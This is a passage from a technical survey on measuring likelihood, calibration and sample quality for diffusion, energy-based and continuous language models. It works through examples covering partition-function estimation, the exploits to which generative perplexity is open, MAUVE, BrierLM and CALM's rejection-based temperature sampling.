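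Real denoisers can come close to this on small problems. Jeon and colleagues assigned random probabilities to 128 DNA sequences of eight letters and trained a model on a million samples, nearly 8,000 per sequence on average. The estimated likelihoods closely matched the true ones. They also matched closely in a second test, where the model estimated the likelihood of 16 letters of DNA given the 16 before them, and each letter depended on the previous four.

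Language is far from these conditions. As Nie and colleagues note, recovering the true distribution would take unlimited data, a large enough network and optimal training. A passage of 4,096 tokens, the length used to train LLaDA, has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible sets of visible tokens, and each training step on the passage covers only one. The network's predictions for almost all the other sets must therefore generalize from similar cases, and they may be inconsistent with one another. The DUEL results confirm this inconsistency. With an optimal denoiser, filling in one token at a time would give the same perplexity whether the order was left-to-right, greedy or random. For the BD3-LM model, the perplexities were 21.46, 22.04 and at most 23.52, respectively.

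For a trained model, then, the loss approximates the likelihood of the text in the data, with an error of unknown size for any one text. It may still be accurate enough to compare groups of texts. Jeon and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text and found that it gave clearly lower likelihoods to unrelated continuations from GPT-4 than to the real continuations of held-out passages. They also found that LLaDA tends to give higher likelihoods to continuations by Llama 3.1 than to the original text, in both English and Chinese, and suggested that Llama 3.1 may have influenced LLaDA's training. The experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that text from language models is generally more predictable than text by people.

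## Can an energy be turned into a probability?

The ELBO and DUEL both add up log-probabilities from a denoiser. This works because the denoiser's outputs are already normalized, meaning that at each position they sum to 1 over the vocabulary. An energy-based model gives only an energy, E(x), for a whole text x, and needs the partition function, Z, to turn it into a probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x′)) over all possible texts x′

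If the model responds to a prompt, the sum covers every possible response, so each prompt has its own Z.

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸ continuations. An AR model also normalizes, but only over the next token, so 40 tokens take 40 sums of 50,096 terms, or about two million terms in total. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the AR model replaces the intractable sums over later tokens with learned conditional probabilities, but no longer has a single energy for the whole text.

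Researchers who want probabilities from an energy have therefore estimated Z, built models in which Z is 1 by design, or trained an AR model to imitate the energy-based one.

### Correcting a model that already has probabilities

Deng and colleagues used a residual energy-based model. It starts from an AR model and uses the energy only as a correction:

p(x) = p_AR(x) · exp(−E(x)) / Z

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers.

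| Answer | AR probability | Energy | AR probability × exp(−energy) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.096 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.544 | 0.471 |
| Total | 1 | – | 1.154 (= Z) | 1 |

Ranking two answers does not require Z, because Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. C is 0.544 / 0.500, or 1.09, times as probable as A. The energies alone do not determine the ranking. If C had an energy of −0.9, its product would be 0.492 and it would rank below A, although its energy would still be lower than A's.

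Perplexity and absolute confidence do require Z. Without dividing by Z, C would seem to have a probability of 0.544 rather than 0.471, and the error can be much larger. Adding 5 to all three energies makes every product, and Z, about 148 times smaller, but leaves the final probabilities unchanged. Energies for two different prompts may differ by such a constant. A user can therefore safely compare energies for several answers to one question (together with the AR probabilities, in a residual model), but not for answers to different questions, which is the comparison AUROC over a benchmark makes.

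Deng and colleagues trained the energy network as a classifier, teaching it to give low energy to real continuations and high energy to those generated by the AR model. With a perfect classifier, the correction would turn the AR model's distribution into that of the data, and Z would be 1 for every prompt. Real classifiers are imperfect, so the researchers still had to estimate Z.

### Why sampled estimates flatter the model

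In the residual form, Z is the average of exp(−E(x)) over texts that the AR model generates. An obvious way to estimate log Z is to sample n texts, average exp(−E(x)) over them and take the logarithm. The average is right in expectation, but its logarithm tends to be too low because of Jensen's inequality, which also makes the ELBO a lower bound. When the estimate is too low, every text looks more probable than it is under the model, and perplexity looks too good.

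In the three-answer example, the true log Z is 0.143. With a single sample, the estimate is just minus the energy of that sample, which averages −0.100. With two samples, the estimate averages 0.012. For larger samples the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Deng and colleagues used this regularity to build a second estimator. If Tₙ is the estimate from n samples, the second estimator is

(2n − 1) · Tₙ − 2(n − 1) · Tₙ₋₁

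This combination reverses the sign of the main part of the bias, so the result is too high by about as much as Tₙ is too low. For n = 2, its average is 3 × 0.012 + 2 × 0.100 = 0.236. The true value lies between the two averages, 0.012 and 0.236.

The proof guarantees this only when n is large enough, and for a real model nobody knows how large that is. Suppose that one text in a million has an energy of −20 and the others have an energy of 0. The rare text adds about 485 to Z and the others together add 1, so log Z is about 6.2. A sample of 100,000 texts will miss the rare one about nine times in ten, and both estimators will then agree on a log Z of exactly 0. That error would make the reported perplexity of a 40-token text about 14% too low.

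With 100,000 samples, Deng and colleagues obtained these perplexities for 40-token continuations of news articles:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| AR model, 203 million parameters | 17.57 |
| Larger AR model, 408 million parameters | 15.74 |
| Small AR model plus left-to-right energy network, 203 million more | 15.57–15.58 |
| Small AR model plus bidirectional energy network, 125 million more | 14.61–14.64 |

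The bidirectional network had the advantage of reading the whole continuation in both directions before scoring it, which an AR model can't do. The narrow ranges show that the two estimators agreed, but they are not error bars. At the last of the 40 positions, only one token remained to sum over, so the researchers could check the estimates against exact values. The two matched very closely, but this position is also the easiest to estimate and the one where the energy helps least.

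Human judgments offer some independent support. Raters compared continuations of 333 news passages, and for 58% of the passages, more raters preferred the model with the smaller bidirectional network than the larger AR model. But raters did not clearly prefer the larger AR model to the smaller AR model, despite a difference of almost two points in perplexity, so human preference seems to be a weak check on perplexity.

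A residual model also has next-token probabilities, but they take a lot of computation. Finding the probability of one token requires averaging exp(−energy) over possible continuations after that token, then dividing by the same average over all continuations. In one illustration, Deng and colleagues considered only the AR model's 128 most likely next words and sampled 10,000 completions for each, or 1.28 million for a single position. After the words "a legally binding and", the correction lowered the probability of a second "binding" from 0.39 to 0.18.

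### One partition function per denoising step

*Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (Xu, Geffner and colleagues, 2024) applies the residual form to masked diffusion. A denoiser predicts the masked tokens independently, so it can produce mismatched pairs such as "she sell". In the Energy-Based Diffusion Language Model (EDLM), the denoiser proposes several complete texts, and an energy function scores each one as a whole. The sampler picks one at random, with low-energy proposals more likely, and then masks part of it again for the next step.

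Each partially masked text now has its own Z, a sum over all the ways of filling its masks. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 and texts of 1,024 tokens, there are around 10⁴⁸¹² ways to fill them at the first step. Estimating the ELBO would require computing Z for every sampled masked version of the text.

Xu and colleagues tried three energies. One came from a classifier trained to tell real text from the denoiser's proposals, much as in the earlier work. Another was log p_denoiser(x) − log p_AR(x), where p_AR is the probability from an existing AR model. The denoiser's probability then cancels, leaving p_AR(x) / Z, where Z is the AR model's total probability for all texts that contain the visible tokens in the right places. Both need the sampling estimators.

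The self-normalized version treats every visible token as certain and multiplies the autoregressive probabilities of the masked tokens only. These products add up to 1 over all the ways of filling the masks, so there is no normalizing constant to estimate. The drawback is that each masked token's probability depends only on the tokens to its left. If "Angeles" is visible and the position before it is masked, "Los" gets the same probability as if "Angeles" were not there.

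| Model, on OpenWebText | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| AR model | 17.56 |
| MDLM, the diffusion model without an energy | ≤ 23.83 |
| EDLM, classifier energy | 21.52 (estimated upper bound) |
| EDLM, AR energy | 20.49 (estimated upper bound) |
| EDLM, self-normalized | 17.58 |

The match in the last row follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that a diffusion model has caught up with AR models. The ELBO weights its samples so that each position counts once on average. In the self-normalized version, a masked token's log-probability is the AR model's value regardless of what else is masked. The ELBO therefore reduces to the AR model's own log-likelihood, and the remaining difference of 0.02 is probably numerical error. On Penn Treebank the two figures differ more, at 89.73 and 82.05, but there Xu and colleagues took the AR result from an earlier paper, which may have used a different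 setup.

The other two EDLM figures may be too low for a different reason. The published formula uses the joint probability of all the masked tokens, which is correct for a denoiser that predicts tokens independently but not for one that captures how they depend on each other. For example, if two tokens always match and are equally likely to take either of two values, no model can encode the pair in less than one bit on average. A perfect energy-based denoiser needs one bit when both tokens are masked and none when only one is, so the formula gives an average of half a bit. If the evaluation followed the formula, some of the improvement over 23.83 may not be real.

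EDLM's sampler was up to 1.3 times as fast as the plain diffusion model's at the same text quality, as judged by another language model. This practical benefit does not depend on the figures above. Later work has also related energies to language models through a theory of what AR models already contain and through networks that minimize an energy as they compute.

### The energy inside an AR model

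*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that every AR model corresponds to exactly one energy-based model with the same distribution over texts, and vice versa. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, computing the energy from an AR model takes on the order of V × T operations, while computing the AR model from an energy takes on the order of V to the power T.

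The three-answer example shows where the extra computation comes from. Suppose that answers A and B both begin with "Yes" and C begins with "No". The correction lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.8 (0.5 + 0.3) to 0.529 (0.433 + 0.096). An AR model that reproduces the corrected distribution has to give "Yes" a probability of 0.529 at the first step, before it has generated any of the text that gives B its high energy. Its first prediction must therefore already include a sum over all possible endings. In the notation of Blondel and colleagues, the score of a token is its immediate reward plus a term for the value of everything that could follow it.

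The theorem assumes that each model can represent any function. A real AR network has to approximate the sum over endings from the preceding tokens alone, which may be much harder than scoring a finished text. Blondel and colleagues show that the resulting divergence between the two distributions is at most 2T times the largest error in any token score. For T = 1,000 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 20 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). This is too large to guarantee that the distributions are close, although the actual divergence may be far smaller. In experiments on synthetic languages small enough to compute Z exactly, an energy-based transformer and an AR transformer reached the same loss, as the theory predicts.

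The correspondence also applies to reinforcement learning on language models. The usual objective rewards good responses and penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. Blondel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution is the reference model's probability times exp(reward), divided by Z. This is a residual energy-based model whose energy is minus the reward. Training an AR model on this objective therefore makes it approximate the energy-based model without computing Z. The trained model gives exact probabilities for the text it generates, but these only approximate the energy-based model's probabilities.

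### Transformers that minimize an energy

An Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) uses an energy to make each prediction. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained versions with up to 800 million parameters. To predict the next token, an EBT does the following:

1. Start with a random candidate for the distribution over the vocabulary.
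2. Compute the energy of the candidate together with the text so far.
3. Change the candidate slightly in the direction that lowers the energy.
4. Repeat until the energy stops falling or the steps run out.

Training compares the final candidate with the actual next token, using the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary autoregressive model. The text version therefore has normalized next-token probabilities, and its perplexity can be computed without a partition function. In one comparison, the EBT had a worse perplexity than a standard transformer on its pretraining data (33.43 against 31.36) but a better one on three of four other datasets. Taking more steps and choosing the lowest-energy candidate improved its perplexity on unfamiliar data by up to 29%.

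The energy is a separate output, and this training does not make it equal the negative log-probability of the token. The loss depends on the energy only through its slope, which determines how the candidate changes. Adding a different constant to the energy for each context would therefore leave the predictions and the loss unchanged. Using the energy to choose among candidates for the same token is well founded, but the training does not determine whether the energy should be higher at one token than at another.

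### Does a low energy mean a reliable answer?

Gladstone and colleagues nevertheless argue that an EBT learns to represent uncertainty through its energy. For text, their evidence is a plot of each token's energy at each step for two sentences. Easy tokens such as "the" and "but" reached low energies quickly, while harder tokens such as "fox" and "problem" kept higher energies that converged less readily. A similar plot for a video shows high energy while the scene is nearly empty and lower energy once a blue garment appears.

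These examples are suggestive, but they don't test calibration. The paper describes a strong correlation between energy and difficulty, but its main text gives no correlation coefficient, ECE or AUROC. "Fox" may not be a hard token either. If it comes from the familiar "quick brown fox" sentence, a model that had learned the sentence would find the word easy to predict. A better test would also include the EBT's own token probabilities, because an energy is useful as a confidence score only if it provides information that those probabilities don't.

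Another energy-based language model, *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025), redesigns the GPT architecture so that each pass through the network is a step down an energy landscape, but it still outputs a distribution over the next token. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (Dotlačil and Takmaz, 2026) uses this model to compare energy with surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word, but not with correctness.

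One experiment used 24 pairs of sentences like "the firemen that called the residents" and "the firemen that the residents called". People read "called" more slowly in the second version. The model's surprisal (negative log-probability) at the verb hardly differed between the two (t = 0.1), but the energy from the fifth of its six passes was clearly higher in the second (t = 15.3). Energy is therefore not the same quantity as surprisal in this model, and it contains information that surprisal doesn't.

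The results depend heavily on the choice of pass, however. Energy from the sixth pass showed no significant difference at the verb. In a collection of reading times for stories, higher energy from the fifth pass went with slower reading, while higher energy from the sixth went with faster reading. Dotlačil and Takmaz list the number of steps the model needs to settle as a measure for future work. A signal that predicts reading times may also have little to do with whether the model's answer is right.

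The strongest evidence that energy tracks correctness comes from puzzles. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trained small models that solve a puzzle by adjusting an internal state to lower its energy. Their Sudoku model solved 99.4% of 422,786 difficult puzzles with one attempt, and 99.9% when it made five attempts and kept the one with the lowest energy. Correct attempts ended at lower energies than wrong ones, and choosing by energy worked nearly as well as choosing with knowledge of the solution.

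On mazes, choosing among five attempts raised accuracy only from 87.4% to 88.3%. Either the energy was worse at identifying the right path, or the five attempts tended to fail together. Both tasks compared attempts at the same puzzle, so adding a constant to all of that puzzle's energies would not have changed the choice. A user deciding whether to trust a single answer would have no other attempts to compare it with.

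Chen and colleagues also examined whether the state had stopped changing, which is the idea behind using the number of steps as a measure of uncertainty. In wrong attempts, the state tended to keep changing, partly because training penalized settling on a wrong answer or failing to settle on a right one. Without this penalty, accuracy with one attempt fell from 98.96% to 45.32%. Even with it, some attempts settled on wrong solutions, and choosing an attempt by its energy worked better than choosing the most settled one.

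The penalty is close to a confidence score. It converts the rate of change into a number between 0 and 1, then applies the logarithmic score to that number based on whether the answer is right. Because the logarithmic score is a strictly proper scoring rule, training could in principle make the number a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. The main results do not include an ECE, Brier score or AUROC for this number or for the energy.

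Calibration results exist for "energy" in language models, but the word has several meanings. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) defines the energy of a token position in an ordinary AR model as the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its raw next-token scores, and treats low energy as a sign of confidence. Adding 3 to every raw score lowers this energy by 3 without changing any probability, so two models with identical predictions can have different energies. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a study of factual evidence from language model likelihoods, includes an energy baseline in its ECE and Brier score results. In the title of *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025), "energy-based calibration" means reweighting a model's predictions by an energy, as in the residual form, rather than matching confidence to accuracy. The energy score is a training loss for models that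 predict vectors, and it involves no partition function.

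## Can a model be judged from its samples alone?

Any language model can produce text, even if nobody can compute the text's likelihood. Likelihood estimates can also mislead. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), for example, describes a model that writes reasonably good text although its estimated perplexity is far too high. Researchers therefore often evaluate samples instead. The most common measure, generative perplexity, can give worthless text a good score. A newer measure, BrierLM, is designed to prevent this but needs many samples.

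### Scoring one model's text with another

Generative perplexity is the perplexity of generated text under a separate AR model, usually GPT-2 Large. Ordinary perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, whereas generative perplexity measures how well another model predicts the text that this one writes. Per token, the logarithms split as follows:

log perplexity = entropy of human text + divergence of the model from human text

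log generative perplexity = entropy of the generated text + divergence of the generated text from the scoring model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. In the first line, the entropy is the same for every model, so only a smaller divergence can improve the score. In the second line, the entropy is that of the sampler, and it can be lowered by making the sampled text less varied.

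Suppose that only three texts exist, each one token long, and that the scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A sampler that reproduces these probabilities has an entropy of 1.04 and a divergence of 0, so its generative perplexity is 2.83. A sampler that always writes the first text has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 0.69, so its generative perplexity is 2, which is a better score. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) proves that, in general, no sampler can get a lower generative perplexity than one that always writes the scoring model's most probable text.

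Researchers usually also report unigram entropy, the entropy of the token frequencies within each sample, to catch repetitive text. It is low when a few tokens make up most of a text, but it does not show whether the samples differ from one another. Franca and Tong exploited this with samplers that need no training. One of them, Periodic-400, outputs the same text every time by repeating a list of the corpus's 400 most common tokens in order of frequency ("the", "to", "of" and so on).

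| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Overlap between samples | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| AR model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 |
| Plaid, continuous diffusion | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| MDLM, masked diffusion | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |
| CoBit-M, continuous diffusion | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |

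Periodic-400 has better generative perplexity than every trained model in the table except CoBit-M, and the highest unigram entropy of all. A 1,024-token sample contains the list about two and a half times, so GPT-2 can probably predict most of the text by copying from the list's first appearance. The overlap column gives Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the samples share and equals 1 when they are identical.

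Ordinary sampler settings can also change how models rank. If the divergence stays the same, reducing entropy by 0.3 nats per token lowers generative perplexity by 26%. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) shows that small temperature changes can completely reorder three diffusion models while their unigram entropies still look reasonable. The paper proposes running each model at many temperatures and comparing their curves of generative perplexity against entropy. Duo did best at the typical entropy of real text, while CANDI did best at the perplexity that an AR model gives real text.

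This method assumes that unigram entropy ranks samplers in the same order as the entropy of whole texts. Periodic-400 violates this assumption by design, and CoBit-M, a trained model, seems to violate it too. Its unigram entropy of 5.39 is within the range Pynadath and colleagues measured for the middle half of real web texts (5.37 to 5.55), yet its samples overlap heavily. With more sampling steps, CoBit-M and another continuous model reached a lower generative perplexity than real text while their distance from real text grew.

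MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. It turns each text into a vector with GPT-2, groups the vectors into clusters, and compares how the two collections are spread over the clusters. A score near 1 means they are spread similarly, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Because it compares whole collections, MAUVE penalizes a sampler that keeps producing similar texts. But the result depends on what the vectors represent. When Franca and Tong replaced the network that produces the vectors, one model fell from second place to ninth.

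### A test with a blinded judge

Turok and colleagues tested which measures identify the better sampler for a given network. They used a 110-million-parameter BD3-LM, which wrote 1,024 tokens without a prompt, and LLaDA 8B, which wrote 256 tokens after a short opening from a web page. They compared left-to-right order, greedy confidence and probability margin, which fills the positions where the two most likely tokens differ most in probability. In each comparison, both samplers filled the same number of tokens per step (one, two, four or eight), so they used the same number of network passes. Each of the three pairs of samplers was compared at all four rates on both models, for a total of 24 comparisons.

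The reference ranking came from an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 5), which compared one text from each of two samplers, without being told which was which, and chose the better one. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and used about 500 pairs per comparison. They counted a comparison as decided if the 95% confidence interval for the win rate excluded 50%. They then checked whether each measure gave the better score to the sampler the judge chose more often.

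| Comparisons | Exact likelihood (DUEL) | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided, 110M model | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Decided, 8B model | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Decided, both models | 14 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| All, including undecided | 21 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

DUEL replays a deterministic sampler on held-out human text, so repetitive writing cannot improve its score. Generative perplexity failed on the small model because left-to-right sampling produced the most repetitive text whenever it filled several tokens per step. One sample degenerated into the word "I" repeated 264 times and had a generative perplexity of 4.76, compared with 336.1 for a garbled but recognizable news report from the probability-margin sampler.

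The larger model did not fall into such loops, which the researchers attribute to a different sampling setting, but individual scores could still be misleading. A fluent passage about volcanoes that ended in gibberish had a generative perplexity of 9.8, better than the 34.1 of a rambling but coherent story that the judge preferred. Generative perplexity averages over tokens, so a smooth beginning can outweigh a broken ending. MAUVE's two misses came at eight tokens per step, where it gave all the small model's samplers the same score, 0.005.

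Twelve of the 14 decided comparisons were of one kind, in which left-to-right order lost to another rule while filling several tokens per step. Left-to-right order fills neighbouring positions together, and neighbouring words tend to depend strongly on each other, so independent draws are especially likely to clash. The text in the decided comparisons was also very poor, with no sampler averaging above 1.11 when the same judge rated samples from 1 to 10. At one token per step, where the text was better, no comparison produced a clear preference. The test is therefore good evidence that generative perplexity can score broken text well, but weak evidence about which measure best separates good samplers.

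The judge is also an imperfect reference. In a separate evaluation by Franca and Tong, one LLM judge's ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.67 with a human ranking, while another judge's had almost none. They also point out that any judge that rates texts individually has the same weakness as generative perplexity, since a sampler can get the highest score by repeating its best text. The agreement between DUEL and the judge therefore applies to the quality of single texts, not their variety.

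### Predicting four tokens as one vector

DUEL does not apply to models that predict vectors. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, CALM. An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress and restore data, turns each chunk of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers and back. It restores more than 99.9% of tokens correctly, even with substantial noise added to the vector. A transformer reads the text so far, and a small network called the generative head combines the transformer's output with random noise to produce the next vector. The autoencoder's decoder turns this vector into four tokens, which become input for the next step.

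Running the head again with new noise gives another sample from the same distribution, but the head never computes a probability. CALM therefore trains with the energy score, which needs only samples. With x and x′ as independent samples from the head and y as the true vector, the loss is

2 × average distance from x to y − average distance from x to x′

The first term rewards samples close to the truth, and the second rewards variety. Suppose the vector is a single number and the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A head that always outputs 0.5 is always 0.5 away from the truth and has no variety, so its expected loss is 1. A head that outputs 0 or 1 at random is also 0.5 away on average, but its samples differ from each other by 0.5 on average, so its expected loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without the second term, both heads would have an expected loss of 1.

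The energy score is a strictly proper scoring rule when the distances are raised to a power above 0 and below 2. With squared distances, both heads in the example get a loss of 0.5, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, squaring the distances reduced the model's BrierLM score from 4.70 to 0. Training also failed at a power of 0.75, even though the score is strictly proper there. The standard version uses a power of 1 and estimates the average distances from 8 samples from the head and 100 noisy versions of the true vector.

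*Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* had already used this loss for images, and *ESP* (2026) later used it to train a model that generates actions in one step. But the loss is unsuitable for comparing language models because its distances depend on the autoencoder, so evaluation has to compare the decoded tokens instead.

### A Brier score from two samples

BrierLM, which Shao and colleagues designed for CALM, adapts the Brier score to text. For a distribution P over possible outcomes and an actual outcome y, they define the score as

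Brier(P, y) = 2P(y) − Σ P(x)²

This is 1 minus the sum of squared errors over all outcomes, so higher is better. Suppose the truth is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

| Forecast | Expected 2P(y) | Σ P(x)² | Expected Brier score | Expected raw likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 0.6, B 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Certain: A 1, B 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

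Raw likelihood, the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, favours the certain forecast. The Brier score has a second term that penalizes concentrated forecasts, so the honest forecast scores better.

Computing the Brier score directly requires the probability of every outcome, whereas the logarithmic score requires only that of the actual outcome. This is why, according to *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, the logarithmic score was long the only practical choice for whole texts. Two independent samples, x₁ and x₂, avoid the problem. The probability that one sample equals y is P(y), and the probability that the two samples equal each other is Σ P(x)². An unbiased estimate is therefore

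[x₁ = y] + [x₂ = y] − [x₁ = x₂]

where each bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The estimate is 1 if at least one sample is right, −1 if the samples agree on a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. With the honest forecast above, it averages 0.68 when the truth is A and 0.28 when the truth is B, and 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52.

To evaluate CALM, the test program gives it real text as context and samples the next chunk twice. Brier-1 compares single tokens, while Brier-2, Brier-3 and Brier-4 compare sequences of two, three and four tokens, and sequences match only if every token is the same. BrierLM is the geometric mean of the four scores, multiplied by 100. One small CALM model had scores of 21.81, 6.88, 2.59 and 1.25 after multiplying by 100, giving a BrierLM of 4.70. Each score is an unbiased estimate, but the geometric mean adds a small bias and is undefined if a score is negative,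 which can happen when a model assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

The same procedure works for AR models, whose likelihood is also available for comparison. Shao and colleagues measured BrierLM and cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, at many points during the training of their AR baselines. The Pearson correlation was −0.966 and the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was −0.991. Both are negative because lower cross-entropy is better.

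These correlations are encouraging, but they come only from AR models of one design, trained on the same data. Most measures of quality improve during training, so they would correlate anyway. A harder test would be whether BrierLM correctly ranks different kinds of models, which is what CALM uses it for. Masked diffusion models would suit this test, since DUEL can compute their likelihood exactly for many samplers.

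The main results for CALM depend on this kind of comparison. The largest CALM model scored 8.53, close to the largest AR baseline's 8.98, and used 13% less compute for training and 37% less for generating each token. Interpolating between the baselines suggests that an AR model trained with the same compute as the largest CALM model would score about 8.55. On this measure, the largest CALM model saves compute in generation but little or none in training.

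BrierLM also tests only the next four tokens after a real context. A diffusion model that writes hundreds of tokens together could score well even if the later parts of its text are incoherent or do not fit the beginning.

### Rare matches

Exact matches become much less common as sequences get longer. The Brier-4 score above is 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the estimates at 80 positions add up to about 1 on average, and nearly all of them are 0. A score estimated from a small test set is therefore very noisy.

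Reducing the standard error of Brier-4 to 4% of its value takes between 50,000 and 150,000 positions, depending on how often both samples match the real text. This rough calculation assumes that the model's distribution is exactly right and that the positions are independent. A 4% error in Brier-4 alone moves BrierLM by about 1%. For Brier-1, the same relative precision takes only about 2,000 to 8,000 positions. Drawing more samples at each position also reduces the error, because every pair of samples can contribute to the last term of the estimate.

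In the CALM experiments, increasing the number of noisy target vectors from 100 to 200 changed BrierLM from 4.70 to 4.67, and increasing the number of model samples from 8 to 12 changed it from 4.70 to 4.72. Either change could be noise, so differences of less than 1% deserve caution. Sentence-level models need a different method because two sampled sentences would almost never match. Exact matching also gives no credit for a paraphrase.

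Among later papers on continuous models, *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) uses a squared score like Brier's for training. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) examined CALM, including how faithfully its vectors turn back into tokens. *RangeSWA* (2026) still evaluates models with generative perplexity, along with unigram entropy and a count of repeated four-word sequences. Franca and Tong recommend combining an LLM judge with two entropy measures and several comparisons between collections of texts. They leave out BrierLM, but they study text written without a prompt, and BrierLM needs real text as context.

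### Temperature by rejection

CALM also outputs no probabilities for temperature to adjust, so Shao and colleagues use repeated sampling instead. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler draws two chunks, keeps the result if they are identical, and tries again if they are not. If three chunks have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chances of drawing each one twice are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by the total, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, the same result as the usual temperature calculation. In general, a temperature of 1/n requires n identical draws.

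Other temperatures need a second stage. At temperature 0.8, the exponent 1/T is 1.25, so the sampler draws one candidate chunk and accepts it with probability equal to the chunk's probability raised to the power 0.25. To do this without computing the chunk's probability, the sampler keeps drawing chunks and accepts the candidate if one matches it. After the i-th mismatch, with probability 0.25 / i, it abandons the candidate and starts over.

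The method is exact but can be slow. At a temperature of 0.5, the three-chunk example takes 2 / 0.46 ≈ 4.3 draws on average. Real chunks repeat far less often. If two draws match with probability 0.0125, the average is 160 draws. Each draw needs only the generative head and the decoder, and many can run in parallel. But lower temperatures require more identical draws and quickly become impractical. Temperatures just below 1 can also take many draws, because the second stage may need a very rare chunk to appear again. In the worst case, the number of draws approaches the number of possible chunks, about 3 × 10²⁰ for four tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000.

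A faster approximation draws one batch and looks for repeats. If A appears three times and B twice in a batch of ten, A provides three matching pairs and B one, so at a temperature of 0.5 the sampler chooses A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. If nothing repeats often enough, it accepts fewer matches. The output distribution approaches the correct one as the batch grows, but it can be far off at practical batch sizes. At a temperature of 1/3, a batch of 100 gave about the same balance of accuracy and variety as an autoregressive model at 0.6, and a batch of 200 matched an autoregressive model at 0.5. So the stated temperature is a poor guide to how concentrated the output is unless the batch size is also known.

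Even the exact method does not quite reproduce ordinary temperature sampling. It applies the temperature to the distribution over whole chunks, while an autoregressive sampler applies it to each token's distribution in turn, so the two generally give different probabilities to the same four tokens.

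## What can be measured when a model predicts sentences or latent vectors?

BrierLM needs samples that sometimes match exactly, so models that predict a whole sentence at once need other measures. Their likelihood is an integral over latent vectors:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) · p(z) dz

Here x is the next piece of text and z is a latent vector that represents it. The model assigns z a density p(z) given the current context, and p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder turns z into exactly x. Uncertainty can therefore come from both the choice of the next idea and the decoder's wording of it.

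### Ideas and wordings

Suppose a story begins "Mia opened the box", and the next sentence is equally likely to say that the box held a kitten or that it was empty. For each idea, the decoder chooses between two wordings with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If "It was empty" is the more likely wording for the empty box, its probability is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The entropy of the next sentence is 1.30 nats, of which 0.69 comes from the choice of idea and 0.61 from the wording.

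The decoder alone gives "It was empty" a probability of 0.7, twice the right value, because it already has the vector for an empty box. It would still give the sentence 0.7 if the model had given the idea of an empty box a probability of only 0.01.

For factual questions, uncertainty about the idea matters more than uncertainty about its wording. A concept-level model could in principle treat "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as one idea with a single confidence, but it usually can't provide p(z). How the uncertainty divides between idea and wording also depends on the decoder. If the vector determines the exact wording, the decoder adds no uncertainty, and p(z) covers both.

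### Why squared error predicts the average

The simplest way to train a sentence predictor is to minimize the squared distance between the predicted vector and the vector of the real next sentence. Suppose the kitten vector and the empty-box vector are a distance d apart. A model that always predicts one of them has a squared error of 0 half the time and d² the other half, which averages d²/2. A model that always predicts the midpoint has a squared error of (d/2)², or d²/4, every time. Training therefore favours the midpoint, even though that point may not correspond to a sensible sentence.

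A single predicted vector also doesn't show how uncertain the model is, because it could be either a confident prediction of one sentence or a midpoint between two very different sentences.

Diffusion models often train with squared error, but they avoid this problem by working in steps. They learn to predict the clean vector from a noisy version of it. When the noise is heavy, the best prediction is still near the midpoint. As the noise decreases, the vector moves towards one of the two sentences, and the best prediction moves with it. Different starting noise leads to different sentences, so repeated runs can reveal both possibilities.

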